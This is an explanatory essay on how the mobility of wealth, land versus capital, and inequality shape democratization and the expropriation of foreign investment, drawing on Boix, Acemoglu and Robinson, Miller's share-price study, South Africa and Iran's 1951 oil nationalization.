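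An affluent middle class can protect the rich much as mobile wealth does. If the median voter owns 0.8, the tax is 20 per cent even when nobody can move their wealth. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore describe the middle class as a buffer between rich and poor. Countries with a lot of mobile capital often have a large middle class too, which makes it harder to judge how much mobility matters in practice.

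### Land and capital

The models so far have treated the rich as owners of a single kind of wealth. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that landowners have more to fear from democracy than industrialists do. If a field is taxed too heavily, its owner can do little except leave it unused. An owner of capital can stop investing, switch to business that the government doesn't tax, or send money abroad. A government can also divide an estate among the people who work on it, sometimes with a gain in output, but a seized factory may not run well without its owner's knowledge and contacts.

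Voters who want as much revenue as possible will therefore tax land more heavily than capital. They raise each tax until a further rise would add no revenue after the losses it causes, and they reach that point sooner with capital. Suppose they tax income from land at 60 per cent and income from capital at 20 per cent. An elite that gets three-quarters of its income from land and the rest from capital loses half of its income in a democracy, while one with the opposite mix loses 30 per cent. If a coup would cost either elite 40 per cent of its income through disruption, only the landed elite gains by staging one.

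When landowners and industrialists are different people, the landowners want the coup at these tax rates and the industrialists oppose it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite acts on its combined gains and losses, so in this example a coup occurs only if land provides more than half of the elite's income. As industry's share of that income grows, the elite as a whole becomes less hostile to democracy, even if every landowner still wants the coup.

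Industrialists also have reasons to accept democracy besides being able to escape taxes. A factory needs suppliers who deliver on time, customers who can pay and workers who turn up, and violence disrupts all of these. Farming depends less on such relationships, and the land is still there when the fighting stops. So an owner whose factory is almost impossible to move might still accept democracy, because fighting to prevent it would do too much damage to his business.

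Landowners may also have relied on labour laws that a democracy would abolish. Guatemala had forced labour until its first democratic government came to power in 1945, and its coffee planters stood to lose cheap workers as well as land. Acemoglu and Robinson think such coercion suits farming better than industry.

A government can redistribute land, but it cannot take a surgeon's training and give it to someone else. It can tax the surgeon's earnings, but only if she keeps working. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that democracy should threaten elites less as education becomes a larger part of their wealth.

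For evidence, Acemoglu and Robinson compare western Europe with Latin America. Britain and France were mainly urban when they moved towards full democracy in the 1870s. Their new voters got social reforms and some redistribution of income, but no party with a serious chance of power tried to share out the country's capital. Brazil, Guatemala and Venezuela were mainly rural when they democratized in the 1940s, and the rural poor demanded land. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret the coups in Venezuela in 1948, Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as responses to such demands.

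Chile is the weakest of these cases. Salvador Allende's government took over banks, mines and factories as well as estates, so industrialists had their own reasons to want it gone, and the economy was in a deep depression. The wider comparison between Latin America and western Europe has a similar problem, because Latin America was more unequal as well as more rural, and inequality alone could have made its elites fear democracy.

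El Salvador is a better test because it is one country that changed over time. After the 1940s, some of its elite moved into industry and mechanized cotton farming. This newer group lost more from the civil war than the old coffee planters, and it was central to the push for compromise that began in the 1980s. But it seems to have wanted peace because the fighting was expensive, which supports the argument about the cost of violence more than the argument about exit.

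Costa Rica shows that a farming country can be democratic when its land is more evenly spread. In the nineteenth century its government gave land to almost anyone willing to grow coffee. In Guatemala and El Salvador, people with political connections took over large areas and turned them into big estates. All three countries grew coffee on land that nobody could move, yet Costa Rica has been a democracy since 1948, while the other two had long periods of dictatorship and civil war. Fixed wealth seems to be more of an obstacle to democracy when a few great landowners hold it, which agrees with Boix's view that inequality and immobility are most dangerous together.

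### Open capital markets

Even before a country opens its capital markets, the rich can avoid some taxes by spending their money or moving it into informal business. Once it does, they can also send money to Panama or the Cayman Islands. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, capital that earns r at home and a net return of r* abroad stays as long as r(1 − t) is at least r*, where t is the tax rate. So if owners can earn 10 per cent at home and 7 per cent abroad, voters in a democracy can tax their returns at up to 30 per cent.

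This is the same ceiling as in Boix's model, since an owner who moves gives up 30 per cent of his income. The formula also shows that the ceiling depends on how profitable the country is. If capital is scarce at home and earns 14 per cent, it will stay until the tax reaches 50 per cent.

No capital leaves in this model, because voters know it would leave if they taxed too much, and they keep taxes low enough to prevent that. Low capital flight is therefore poor evidence that owners have no power, since an effective threat to move capital would also keep it low. The lower tax makes the rich less willing to pay for repression before democratization or for a coup afterwards.

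Opening the borders can also bring capital in. Acemoglu and Robinson expect foreign investment in a poor country to raise wages and lower the return on capital, which narrows the gap between rich and poor. Voters then want a lower tax even if nobody threatens to leave. Trade can have the same effect in a country with plenty of workers and little capital.

The rich also lose more from violence when markets are open. In a closed economy, a coup that destroys some capital makes the rest scarcer and more valuable, which partly compensates its owners at the workers' expense. Suppose half of national income goes to the owners of land and capital, and a coup destroys 36 per cent of what they own. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of a closed economy, the owners' income falls by only 20 per cent. In an open economy, their income falls by the full 36 per cent because world markets set the return on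 capital.

Trade can have the opposite effect where land is plentiful. Before the First World War, farm exports made landowners in Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay much richer. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, this should have made democracy less likely. Argentina still introduced effective male suffrage in 1912, near the end of the boom, though the coup of 1930 suggests its elite never became comfortable with the result.

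Acemoglu and Robinson call these conclusions suggestive and say nobody had yet tested them, although later researchers have tried. They also treat globalization as outside a country's control, while accepting that its politicians have some influence over it. This assumption matters more for money than for goods, because a new democratic government that wants to tax the rich has an obvious motive to restrict the movement of money.

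*Political Transition in a Small Open Economy* points out that the rich could respond to democracy in a very unequal country by sending their capital abroad instead of staging a coup. The threat of capital flight restrains voters only to the extent that they mind losing the capital. Poor people who expect little benefit from it, in wages or tax revenue, may decide to tax it heavily and let it leave.

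### When democracy offers too little

Elites have other ways to limit what a majority can do. Before General Pinochet gave up power in Chile, his government wrote a constitution that gave conservative rural areas more than their share of seats and tried to preserve a military veto. In Colombia, the two traditional parties manipulated electoral rules to keep left-wing parties out. *Our Argument* treats such arrangements as helpful to democracy up to a point, because they make an elite more willing to allow elections and less likely to overthrow the winners.

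The elite can also keep too much power under democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think that citizens accept democracy in place of revolution because it gives them a larger share of what the country produces. If elections change very little because the elite still holds so much power, the citizens may revolt anyway, and the elite will have to rely on force again. Colombia illustrates both halves of the argument, since it had one of the most durable electoral systems in Latin America and also a guerrilla war that lasted half a century.

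Acemoglu and Robinson warn that, under globalization, the threat of capital flight may keep taxes so low that democracy gives citizens nothing worth having and does not make the country more stable.

In the example, the poor could get 0.50 each from a revolution. A democracy with a σ of 0.2 gives them exactly that, which is just enough to prevent one. If σ falls to 0.1, the highest possible tax is 10 per cent and a poor person in a democracy gets 0.455, so the poor would rather revolt. The rich accept democracy only when σ is below about 0.36, so democracy is acceptable to both groups only when σ is between 0.2 and about 0.36. With other numbers, the range would be wider or narrower, or it might not exist.

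Very mobile wealth can therefore leave the rich worse off. When σ is 0.1, each rich person would get 5.30 in a peaceful democracy with a 20 per cent tax, compared with 4.40 under repression, so as a group they would gladly pay the tax. But each of them keeps 80 per cent of his income if he leaves his capital at home and 90 per cent if he sends it abroad, and one person's tax is too small to affect the chance of a revolution. So they all send their capital abroad, the government can't raise enough to satisfy the poor, and the rich have to pay for repression. They would be better off if it were harder for all of them to move their capital abroad.

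This conclusion depends on the assumption that a revolution takes everything the rich own. If they can move money out to avoid a tax, they may be able to move it out ahead of a revolution too. The poor would find much less to seize and would get less than the 0.50 they were hoping for. That makes revolution less attractive, but it also removes the pressure that leads an elite to extend the vote. Both effects would tend to keep a country under whatever form of government it already had, which is roughly the pattern Hugh-Jones found among countries with financially open neighbours.

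## Do countries become more democratic when wealth can leave?

Boix's model implies that democracy should be more common where wealth is evenly spread and easy to move. In *Democracy and inequality* (2001), an early version of the argument, he tested this on about 50 countries, mostly from 1965 to 1990, and on historical data going back a century and a half. His 2003 book used two datasets, one covering 1950 to 1990 and the other 1850 to 1980.

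### Stand-ins for mobility

Boix wanted the longer period because most research on democracy looked only at recent decades, when democracies were usually rich and industrial. He pointed out that Norway, Switzerland and the north-eastern United States had at least partly democratic governments in the early nineteenth century, when most of their people still farmed. Their wealth could hardly be moved, so if his model is right, equality must have made democracy acceptable there.

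No statistical office records σ, so Boix used proxies for it. For the post-war years these included the weight of farming in the economy, fuel exports and average schooling, because fields and oil wells can't be moved, while educated people can take their skills with them. For the longer period he used measures such as the share of land in family farms and the share of people who worked outside farming. He found that countries were more likely to become and remain democratic when they were more equal and depended less on farming and oil.

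Each stand-in for mobility could be related to democracy for some other reason. A country with little farming and many schools is usually rich, and scholars had linked wealth to democracy for decades before anyone suggested that exit played a part. Oil money lets a ruler pay for soldiers and subsidies without taxing anybody, which would help him stay in power even if all the other wealth in his country were mobile. *Landowners and Democracy* points out that the share of family farms does not directly measure landed elites or farming that depends on hired labour. It doesn't measure mobility either, since a small farm is as hard to move as a large one.

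Boix's measures of mobile wealth also leave out legal limits on moving money abroad. Britain had such limits from 1939 to 1979, and much of western Europe had similar controls for part of that time. These countries were industrial and well educated, so by Boix's measures their wealth was mobile, but their residents couldn't legally send much of it abroad. The countries taxed the rich heavily and remained democracies.

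Later research supported only part of Boix's result on inequality. Christian Houle reported in 2009 that inequality made democracies more likely to break down but did not affect whether dictatorships became democratic. This finding is hard to reconcile with the simple model, in which the rich make the same calculation in both situations.

The evidence about landowners is more direct. In a 2008 article on Prussia, Daniel Ziblatt studied a 1912 parliamentary vote on reforming an electoral system that gave rich voters far more weight than poor ones. Members from districts where a few people owned most of the land were more likely to oppose the reform. This fits the prediction that owners of fixed wealth resist democracy, although Prussian landlords also stood to lose their dominance of local government and their cheap labour.

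### Measuring openness directly

Freeman and Quinn (2012), in *The Economic Origins of Democracy Reconsidered*, studied financial openness itself. Quinn had earlier used the International Monetary Fund's annual reports on exchange restrictions to build an index of how freely each country let money cross its border. For the period after the Second World War, he and Freeman compared autocracies that were integrated into world finance with autocracies that were closed to it.

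Closed autocracies were most likely to democratize at moderate levels of inequality, while open ones became more likely to democratize as inequality rose. The gap between open and closed autocracies was therefore largest in very unequal countries, where the open ones were more likely to democratize.

Acemoglu and Robinson predict the pattern found in closed autocracies. In a very equal country the poor have little to gain from a revolution, and in a very unequal one the rich have too much to lose from democracy. If opening the borders to money removes only the second obstacle, more inequality still makes the poor keener on change but no longer makes the rich so determined to prevent it, so democratization becomes more likely as inequality rises. Boix's simple model can't produce this result. In his model, mobility can make inequality matter less to the rich, but greater inequality never makes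 them more willing to accept democracy.

Freeman and Quinn's explanation depends on diversification, or spreading one's wealth over many countries. The rich person in the earlier example owns 6.4, and would get 4.40 under repression or 2.98 in a democracy that taxed fixed wealth at 60 per cent. Suppose he had already sold half his land to foreigners and used the money to buy foreign shares, which his government can't tax. Voters can still tax every field in the country at 60 per cent, but he now pays that tax on only 3.2. Democracy leaves him with 4.90, so he has no reason to pay for repression. He would prefer democracy even if he held only 37 per cent of his wealth abroad.

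The poor do better here than in Boix's account of mobile wealth because the land can't leave. They don't have to keep the tax low, and each gets the full 0.58. The loss falls on the foreigners who bought the land. If they had seen the tax coming, they would have paid less, so the swap protects only owners who make it before buyers expect the tax. Foreign owners can also work against the government. The United Fruit Company, an American firm with large estates in Guatemala, lobbied Washington against Guatemala's elected government before the coup of 1954.

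Freeman and Quinn argue that diversification also makes it harder for the rich to act together. An owner with most of his money in New York has less reason to help finance a coup at home, and those who still have everything at home can't rely on him. They add that openness changes who owns assets, including land, and how the owners use them. A family that has sold its estate to a foreign company no longer has a landlord's motive to restrict voting.

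But governments choose whether to open their financial markets, and they may do so with democracy in mind. Pond (2018), in *Financial Liberalization*, argues that some autocrats open up to strengthen the economy, so that fewer people will want a revolution. Others find it too difficult to hold on to power and make the elite's wealth mobile before democratizing, to limit what the next government can redistribute. In the second case the prospect of democracy leads to openness, so the two would be correlated even if openness did not help bring about democracy.

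Hugh-Jones avoided part of this problem by using the openness of a country's neighbours, which its own government doesn't choose. He found that countries with open neighbours changed their level of democracy less often. This is hard to reconcile with Freeman and Quinn's result, though he averaged across equal and unequal countries, while they found the biggest difference in unequal ones. An owner also gains little from a neighbour's open market if his own government won't let him send money there.

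### Taxes at the other end

Boix's basic model leaves out taxes abroad, which raise the ceiling on what voters at home can take. With a σ of 0.2 and a foreign tax of 25 per cent, the ceiling is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40 per cent, twice the 20 per cent ceiling without the foreign tax.

The table shows what this does to the earlier example, where each rich person gets 4.40 under repression and σ is 0.2.

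| Foreign tax | Highest tax at home | Rich person's income in a democracy | Poor person's income in a democracy | Do the rich accept democracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 5.30 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 10% | 28% | 4.85 | 0.53 | Yes |
| 25% | 40% | 4.16 | 0.56 | No |
| 50% | 60% | 2.98 | 0.58 | No |

The rich go back to repression once the foreign tax rises above about 20 per cent. At 25 per cent, for example, repression gives them a payoff of 4.40, compared with 4.16 without it. Above 36 per cent, they repress even when moving their wealth costs nothing. At 50 per cent, mobile wealth gives them no more protection than land.

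The rich care about the lowest tax available anywhere, so a single haven can be enough to reassure them if it will take their money and their own government can't trace it. Without a haven, each neighbour that became democratic and raised its taxes would give the remaining elites more reason to fear democracy at home, so democracy should become harder to spread. But countries have often democratized in regional waves, as the political scientist Samuel Huntington observed. Either havens still gave the rich a low-tax place to move their wealth, or other influences, such as foreign pressure and the example of other countries, were stronger.

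### South Africa

South Africa held its first election open to all races in 1994, when it was one of the most unequal countries in the world. Some owners of wealth there could move it out much more easily than others, and foreign banks could do so most easily. In 1985, during an uprising in the Black townships, Chase Manhattan refused to roll over its loans and other banks followed. The currency collapsed, and the government suspended repayment of much of its foreign debt. Over the next few years, many foreign companies sold their South African businesses, often cheaply and to local buyers.

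The wealth of the big South African mining and finance groups was partly mobile. Anglo American, the largest, had substantial holdings abroad, but it could not move its gold mines. The government had restricted residents from sending capital abroad since the early 1960s, so the group put much of its profit into buying other companies at home. White farmers owned land and depended on subsidized credit and on Black workers who had few other choices.

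In September 1985 a group of executives led by Gavin Relly, the chairman of Anglo American, flew to Zambia to meet the exiled leaders of the African National Congress (ANC). The ANC's programme at the time called for public ownership of the mines and banks. Many white farmers, by contrast, supported the Conservative Party, as did white workers and minor officials whose jobs apartheid protected. The party had broken with the government in 1982 because it opposed even a limited sharing of power, and it became the official opposition in 1987. It campaigned against negotiations in a 1992 referendum of white voters, but 69 per cent voted to continue them.

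The farmers and the foreign banks behaved roughly as Boix would expect, but the mine owners did not. They couldn't move the mines, and exchange controls limited what they could do with the profits. If σ were all that mattered, many of them would have sided with the farmers.

Elisabeth Jean Wood argues in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) that business took this position because the losses from prolonged strikes and uprisings had changed its interests. In 1987 hundreds of thousands of miners went on strike for three weeks. Investment fell from more than a quarter of national income in the early 1980s to about 15 per cent in 1993, though a weak gold price and a long recession contributed. Employers needed workers who would turn up and leaders who could make agreements on their behalf, and repression was providing neither. In the model's terms, ρ had risen. Wood applies the same argument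 to El Salvador.

Capital also affected the terms of the settlement. Nelson Mandela defended nationalization when he left prison in 1990, but foreign leaders and investors warned him that it would keep money away, and the ANC dropped it over the next few years. The new constitution protected property and required compensation for expropriation. The government then relaxed exchange controls, and Anglo American moved its main share listing to London in 1999. So some of the largest owners gained much of their freedom to leave after majority rule, whereas in Boix's model they need it beforehand.

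The end of the Cold War is another explanation for the timing. The ANC was losing its Soviet backers, and the government could no longer present itself to Western countries as a barrier to communism. Boix later gave foreign powers a larger role. *Democracy, Development and the International System* (2011) argues that great powers' support for groups inside a country alters the balance between them, and that this support shifts as the international order changes. Sanctions and the bank withdrawals of 1985 also came from abroad, and foreign lenders' ability to leave probably did more to bring about talks than any threat by South African owners to move their own money.

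### Do the rich fear the voters?

All of these tests assume that the rich resist democracy because they expect the poor to vote for redistribution. In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined each regime change between 1980 and 2000 to see whether conflict between rich and poor had played a part. They found such conflict in just over half of the transitions to democracy and in less than a third of the returns to dictatorship. Many of the transitions to democracy took place in very unequal countries, including several in Latin America. In the transitions without such conflict, rulers often gave way because of divisions among themselves or pressure from abroad.

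These counts are a bigger problem for Acemoglu and Robinson than for Boix. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites give up power to avoid a revolution, so the theory can't explain a transition without serious pressure from below. In Boix's theory, elites may give up power quietly when democracy won't cost them much, and a historian looking for class conflict would then find none. But a quiet transition could also mean that nobody was thinking about redistribution, and it is hard to distinguish these two explanations using Haggard and Kaufman's method.

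Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that owners of new wealth have more to fear from the autocrat than from the poor. When a country industrializes, merchants and manufacturers grow rich while the old elite still controls the government, which can tax or seize what they have made. The newly rich support elections and a parliament to protect their property. Income inequality often rises too because the new fortunes are large, so on this account rising inequality can make democracy more likely. Unequal landholding makes democracy less likely because it is a sign that the old elite is still strong.

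This offers another explanation for Freeman and Quinn's data. Inequality may have gone with democratization in open autocracies because a new business class was growing and wanted protection from the ruler, whether or not anyone had diversified abroad. In a later paper, *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, Ansell and Samuels (2018) also found no support for the usual view that inequality lowers the quality of democracies. They argue that economic elites influence the design of democratic institutions and can make those institutions serve elite interests.

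Owners who want democracy as protection against a ruler may want it less if they can move their wealth abroad. Russia is a possible example, since an owner who keeps his profits in London has less need for honest courts in Moscow than one who has to keep them at home. According to Logvinenko (2018), Russian owners repeatedly took majority control of companies before welcoming foreigners as minority shareholders, and capital mobility of this kind can reinforce the rule of a corrupt elite.

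Rulers and their friends can use the same services. According to a 2022 essay in *Democracy and Autocracy*, scholars in the 1990s expected global integration to encourage democracy. The essay is more pessimistic, because authoritarian elites have increasingly used offshore secrecy to stay in power and enrich themselves. Moving wealth abroad protects people who have stolen money as well as people who fear theft, and an index of financial openness doesn't separate the two groups.

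### What do the rich lose?

Acemoglu and Robinson later tested the assumption about redistribution with Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo, in a study published in 2015. They found that democracy raised taxes. Miller (2023) calculates in *Who values democracy?* that their estimates amount to an increase in tax revenue of 2.4 to 4.1 per cent of national income. Inequality also fell in their estimates, but the fall could have been due to chance. One possible reason it wasn't clearer is that much of the extra revenue goes to the middle class, through things like pensions and universities. Another is that the rich find new ways to influence policy. In either case, the typical rich family may lose less than the models assume.

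The economist Max Miller used share prices to study this question. If investors expect democracy to cost them money, they should pay less for shares when it looks likely. Miller collected share prices and dividends from 90 countries between 1816 and 2018, with an average of 65 years per country. He matched them to political scientists' estimates of when moves towards democracy began, including moves that failed.

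The main measure is the dividend yield, the dividends a country's companies pay in a year divided by the price of their shares. In the five years up to the start of a democratization, yields rose by about 20 per cent more than in other periods. For a share that cost 100 and paid a constant 5 a year, a rise of that size would mean the price fell to about 83. The estimates, based on roughly 60 democratizations, ranged from 18 to 26 per cent depending on what else Miller controlled for. The rise was about as large as in a financial crisis, and yields were still high five years after the democratization began.

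Miller concludes that prices fell because investors wanted a higher return to compensate for the risk of redistribution, not because they expected the economy to do badly. Neither national income nor dividends fell noticeably in the next five years, whereas both usually fall after a financial crisis.

From 1918 onwards, yields rose by 20 to 31 per cent around the start of a democratization, but by only 3 to 14 per cent around moves to autocracy and 5 to 14 per cent around international political crises. The difference is statistically convincing mainly when Miller compares each country with others in the same region and year. Without that comparison, it could be due to chance. Share prices did not fall further where communist and other left-wing groups were more active against the regime, which makes fear of revolution a less likely explanation.

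Miller also used a change in the Catholic Church to test whether the prospect of democracy causes the fall in share prices. In January 1959 Pope John XXIII unexpectedly called the Second Vatican Council, and in 1963 he became the first pope to endorse democracy explicitly. The quarter of autocracies that had Catholic majorities in 1963 accounted for 55 per cent of successful democratizations over the next 20 years. Share prices in these countries fell sharply between 1959 and 1963. Afterwards their shares earned 6 to 11 percentage points a year more than shares elsewhere, as one would expect if investors had marked them down for a risk. Limiting the influence of extreme years reduces the gap to between 4 and 7 points.

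This is a clever test, but it relies on nine Catholic autocracies where investors had other reasons to worry. Fidel Castro took power in Cuba the same month the pope called the council, and soon began seizing companies, which must have alarmed investors elsewhere in Latin America. Miller adjusts for price movements shared across each region, which removes some of this problem. In 1961 the pope also urged governments to reduce economic inequality, so investors may have feared both the governments that might replace these autocracies and what the Church would ask of the existing ones.

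Miller then compared countries where democratization succeeded with countries where it failed. Over the 20 years after a success, government revenue as a share of national income rose by 4.8 percentage points relative to the failures. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 100, fell by 2.3 points. The share of income going to employees rose by 6.7 percentage points, though much of that difference came from a drop in their share after failed attempts. Countries where democratization succeeded may have differed in other ways from those where it failed, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

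Higher taxes were only part of what shareholders had to fear from democratization. Bribery and corruption declined during successful democratizations, and more new firms entered the market. In the final version of *Who values democracy?*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* accepted in 2026, Miller attributes about half of the effect on share prices to higher taxes and lower inequality, and the rest to greater competition and more equal government spending. This brings the result closer to Ansell and Samuels than it first appears, because the companies on an autocracy's stock exchange often have political connections, and a manufacturer without them might gain from the change that lowers those companies' share prices.

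Miller's main estimates combine countries where money could leave with countries where it couldn't, so they support Boix's assumption about what the rich fear but don't test his claim about mobility. A sharper test would measure whether share prices fall less when owners are free to send money abroad. Even when they are free to, whoever owns the shares when the price drops takes the loss and can move only what is left. The best-protected owners are those who had already diversified by the time democracy became likely, as Freeman and Quinn's argument implies.

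There are signs that investors held back before countries democratized. Net foreign direct investment, which is what foreign companies invest in a country's businesses minus what its own companies invest in businesses abroad, was lower in the five years before a democratization, mostly because less came in. Investment in buildings and machinery also fell relative to the amount already in place, in data that cover many countries without a stock market. Investment in education and skills rose over the same period. This looks like the slow form of exit, with owners of physical capital declining to reinvest.

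Bond investors reacted similarly when the vote first spread. In *How Did Democracy Emerge?*, Dasgupta and Ziblatt studied government bonds from 26 countries in Europe and the Americas between 1800 and 1920, and found that investors demanded higher returns after major extensions of the vote. Investors worried that the new voters had less interest in repaying the debt, and they disliked the instability that came with mass politics. Default and instability can both hurt lenders without any tax on the rich, so the bond evidence is less specific about redistribution than Miller's.

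Capital often came back once a democracy was in place. *Democracy and Capital Flows* reports that total inflows rose by 1 to 2 per cent of national income after a country became democratic, from an average of 3 per cent under autocracy. Foreign direct investment rose by 0.6 to 1.4 per cent of national income, from an average of 1.4 per cent. These estimates cover about two decades, while Miller's price falls occur around the start of a transition, so both findings can be correct. Investors may stay away while they don't know what the new government will do and return once they find it acceptable. Foreigners who buy after prices have fallen also have less to lose than the local owners who already held shares.

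## What protects wealth that cannot be moved once it is built?

A foreign company that builds a factory, a mine or a power station could have invested its money almost anywhere. Once the project is built, the company can no longer threaten to take that money elsewhere. The economist Raymond Vernon called this problem the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), because the terms a government offers to attract an investment go out of date once the investment exists. According to Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, the first bargain favours the company, but power shifts to the government as the company's assets become hostages.

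Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and earns 15 a year after running costs. The company won't build it for a return of less than 10 a year, so beforehand it will accept a tax of at most 5. Afterwards, if the plant has no resale value, the company has lost the 100 whatever it does, and it will keep the plant running at any tax below 15. If it could move the equipment and earn 6 a year elsewhere, the most the government can take is 9. (The owner would lose 9 of the 15 by moving, so σ is 0.6.)

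If the company expects a tax of 9 once the plant is built, it would keep only 6, so it doesn't build, and the government gets nothing instead of 5. Both would gain from a promise to keep the tax at 5, but the government needs a reason to honor that promise. If the plant has no resale value, the government can collect up to 10 more a year from it by breaking the promise, but loses 5 a year for each later plant that investors then decide not to build. The promise is therefore believable only if the government expects more than two further plants, and more than that if they are many years away.

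Success also makes the original terms look unfair. An oil company that drills several dry holes for every productive well needs a high profit on the productive one to cover the losses on the others, but a government that comes to power ten years later sees only the profit.

A government can take nearly all of an industry's profits through taxation alone, as Venezuela did with oil. Oil companies invested heavily there in the 1940s and 1950s, when the state took around half of their profits. It began raising its share in the late 1950s and was taking 94 per cent by 1974, the year before it nationalized the industry, according to *Comment to "Oil Production in Latin America"*. Rich democracies also raise their share after companies have invested, though usually on a smaller scale. The Canadian province of Alberta did so with its oil royalties after companies had made large investments there.

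### When governments seize

Stephen Kobrin compiled the standard count of expropriations in developing countries. He counted "acts", each covering the forced sale or surrender of any number of foreign firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Counting firms would have been misleading, since Sri Lanka's seizure of 233 tea estates would have outweighed Chile's seizure of the huge Anaconda copper company. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, reports 598 acts in 79 countries between 1960 and 1985. Acts became more common from the mid-1960s, peaked in the 1970s and fell sharply after 1980.

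Kobrin found that governments took less than 5 per cent of foreign-owned firms in developing countries between 1960 and 1976, when expropriation was at its peak. That low rate doesn't show that fixed investments were safe, because companies avoid building where they expect to lose the plant, and a government that can tax away most of the profit has little need to seize anything.

Kobrin suggested four reasons for the decline. Governments had already nationalized nearly all of the most sensitive industries, such as oil and mining, by 1976. Memories of colonial rule were fading. Officials had become better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, so they could get what they wanted without owning them. And governments with large debts needed foreign capital. Only the last reason involves investors' power to withhold money.

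Kennedy puts more weight on politics. Just 28 governments carried out 374 of the 598 acts, and 19 of the 28 had come to power through coups, revolutions or violent struggles for independence. Their leaders often saw foreign ownership as a remnant of colonial rule and felt no obligation to honour contracts signed by governments they considered illegitimate. This is a problem for any protection that relies on a government's promises, because a different government may have to keep them.

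Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied oil nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. They found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. An earlier version of the study, described in their VoxEU article *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*, covered 73 nationalizations between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil was expensive, and they almost stopped when prices fell. In that version, a given country was also more likely to nationalize when its legislature, courts and other institutions placed fewer limits on its leader, so the result doesn't just reflect lasting differences between countries.

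High prices raise a government's immediate gain from seizing a plant more than they raise the value of future investment. If a price spike lifts the plant's earnings from 15 to 30 this year and the agreed tax stays at 5, the government gets 25 more this year by seizing the plant than by taxing it, compared with 10 more at normal prices. The taxes on later plants depend on prices in later years, which may be back to normal.

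A tax that rose with the oil price would let the government share in a boom and still give companies a reason to invest. But such a tax is hard to rely on because, as Guriev and his co-authors point out, the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer.

Other research supports the finding about prices. A boom can be just as dangerous for a mine owner as a political or economic crisis, although *Price or politics?* (Duncan, 2006) observes that people usually blame expropriations on crises. *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments* (Hajzler, 2010) found that seizures had become more frequent again since the mid-1990s, though less so than in the 1970s, and that their timing followed mineral prices. Mining and oil companies were the most exposed. Strangely, the countries that expropriated had a larger share of their foreign investment in natural resources than countries that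 didn't. Investors may have accepted the risk because the profits were high, or because they couldn't find the deposits elsewhere.

Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, adds that nationalizations come in waves. Governments were more likely to nationalize after others had done so, probably because each unpunished case made retaliation look less likely. He counted only the 45 cases in which a state set up a national oil company, and he too found that high prices and weak constraints made nationalization more likely. Iran fits that pattern badly, because it nationalized its oil in 1951, when prices were low and its leader faced more constraints than most leaders of undemocratic countries.

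### Iran, 1951

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, produced all of Iran's oil under a concession that ran until 1993. The British government owned just over half of it. At Abadan, on the Persian Gulf, the company had built the largest oil refinery in the world, which was practically impossible to move.

Iranians objected most to how the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company divided its profits. In 1950 it paid the British Treasury roughly three times as much in tax as it paid Iran in royalties. At the end of that year, American companies in Saudi Arabia agreed to share their profits equally with the Saudi government. Anglo-Iranian moved towards a similar offer early in 1951, but Iran's parliament voted for nationalization in March. Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign for it, became prime minister the following month. Mahdavi thinks the unequal shares explain why Iran nationalized so early,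 while Saudi Arabia waited until 1974. With only two countries to compare, the evidence is suggestive at best.

Britain considered sending troops to Abadan. That September, officials at its Ministry of Fuel and Power wrote of "a duty to stay and use force to protect our interest". The United States opposed an invasion, so Britain instead exploited Iran's dependence on foreign technicians, tankers and buyers. The company withdrew its technicians. Iran had no tanker fleet, and the large Western companies that owned most of the world's tankers refused to carry its oil. The company threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and in 1952 the British authorities detained a tanker carrying it at Aden. Meanwhile, the other companies pumped more in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, so their customers hardly noticed the loss of Iranian oil. Iran's production fell from more than 600,000 barrels a day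 in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952.

Mossadegh did not give in, and in August 1953 the American and British intelligence services backed a coup that removed him. A year later, Iran signed an agreement with a group of foreign companies that would run the industry and share profits equally with the state. Iran kept formal ownership of the oil. Anglo-Iranian lost its monopoly but received some compensation and 40 per cent of the new venture. American companies received another 40 per cent.

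The boycott made the oilfields nearly worthless to the government that had seized them, but the company returned only after a coup. Both methods had become less effective by the 1970s, because producing countries had more trained engineers and could find more buyers, and military intervention was harder to justify. When Arab states cut off oil to the United States in 1973, no Western country responded with military force. That same year, Iran took over from the foreign companies that had been running its oil industry.

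### Substitutes for leaving

Companies that could no longer count on military protection from their home countries relied more on the host government's interest in future investment. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *I'll pay you later*, found that oil companies strengthened this interest by investing slowly. When a company builds up gradually, a government that seizes the first wells gives up the larger taxes still to come, whereas it would have little further investment to lose if the company had spent everything at the start.

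Their main data covered 2,620 oil and gas projects in 49 countries that began producing between 1974 and 1999, all owned or run by the seven largest multinational oil companies. Investment, production and tax payments came about two years later in countries with weak constraints on the leader than in those with strong ones. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, this delay lowers a project's value by about 8 per cent and costs the government around $80 million in tax. Bad roads and slow officials might also cause delays, but the gap first appeared around 1968 to 1973, when Western governments were becoming less willing to defend oil contracts by force. The gap was about four years when a company first entered a country with weak institutions, and it disappeared after the company had dealt with that country for roughly 20 years.

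The prospect of future investment protects companies, though a country with a poor reputation waits longer for its oil and taxes. The protection is weaker against a ruler who badly needs money now, and it depends on other investors caring about what happened to the last one. In 2007 Venezuela forced foreign oil companies to give up control of their projects. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left, but Total, Statoil, BP and Chevron stayed on as minority partners, which suggests that the government had less to fear from its reputation than the theory implies.

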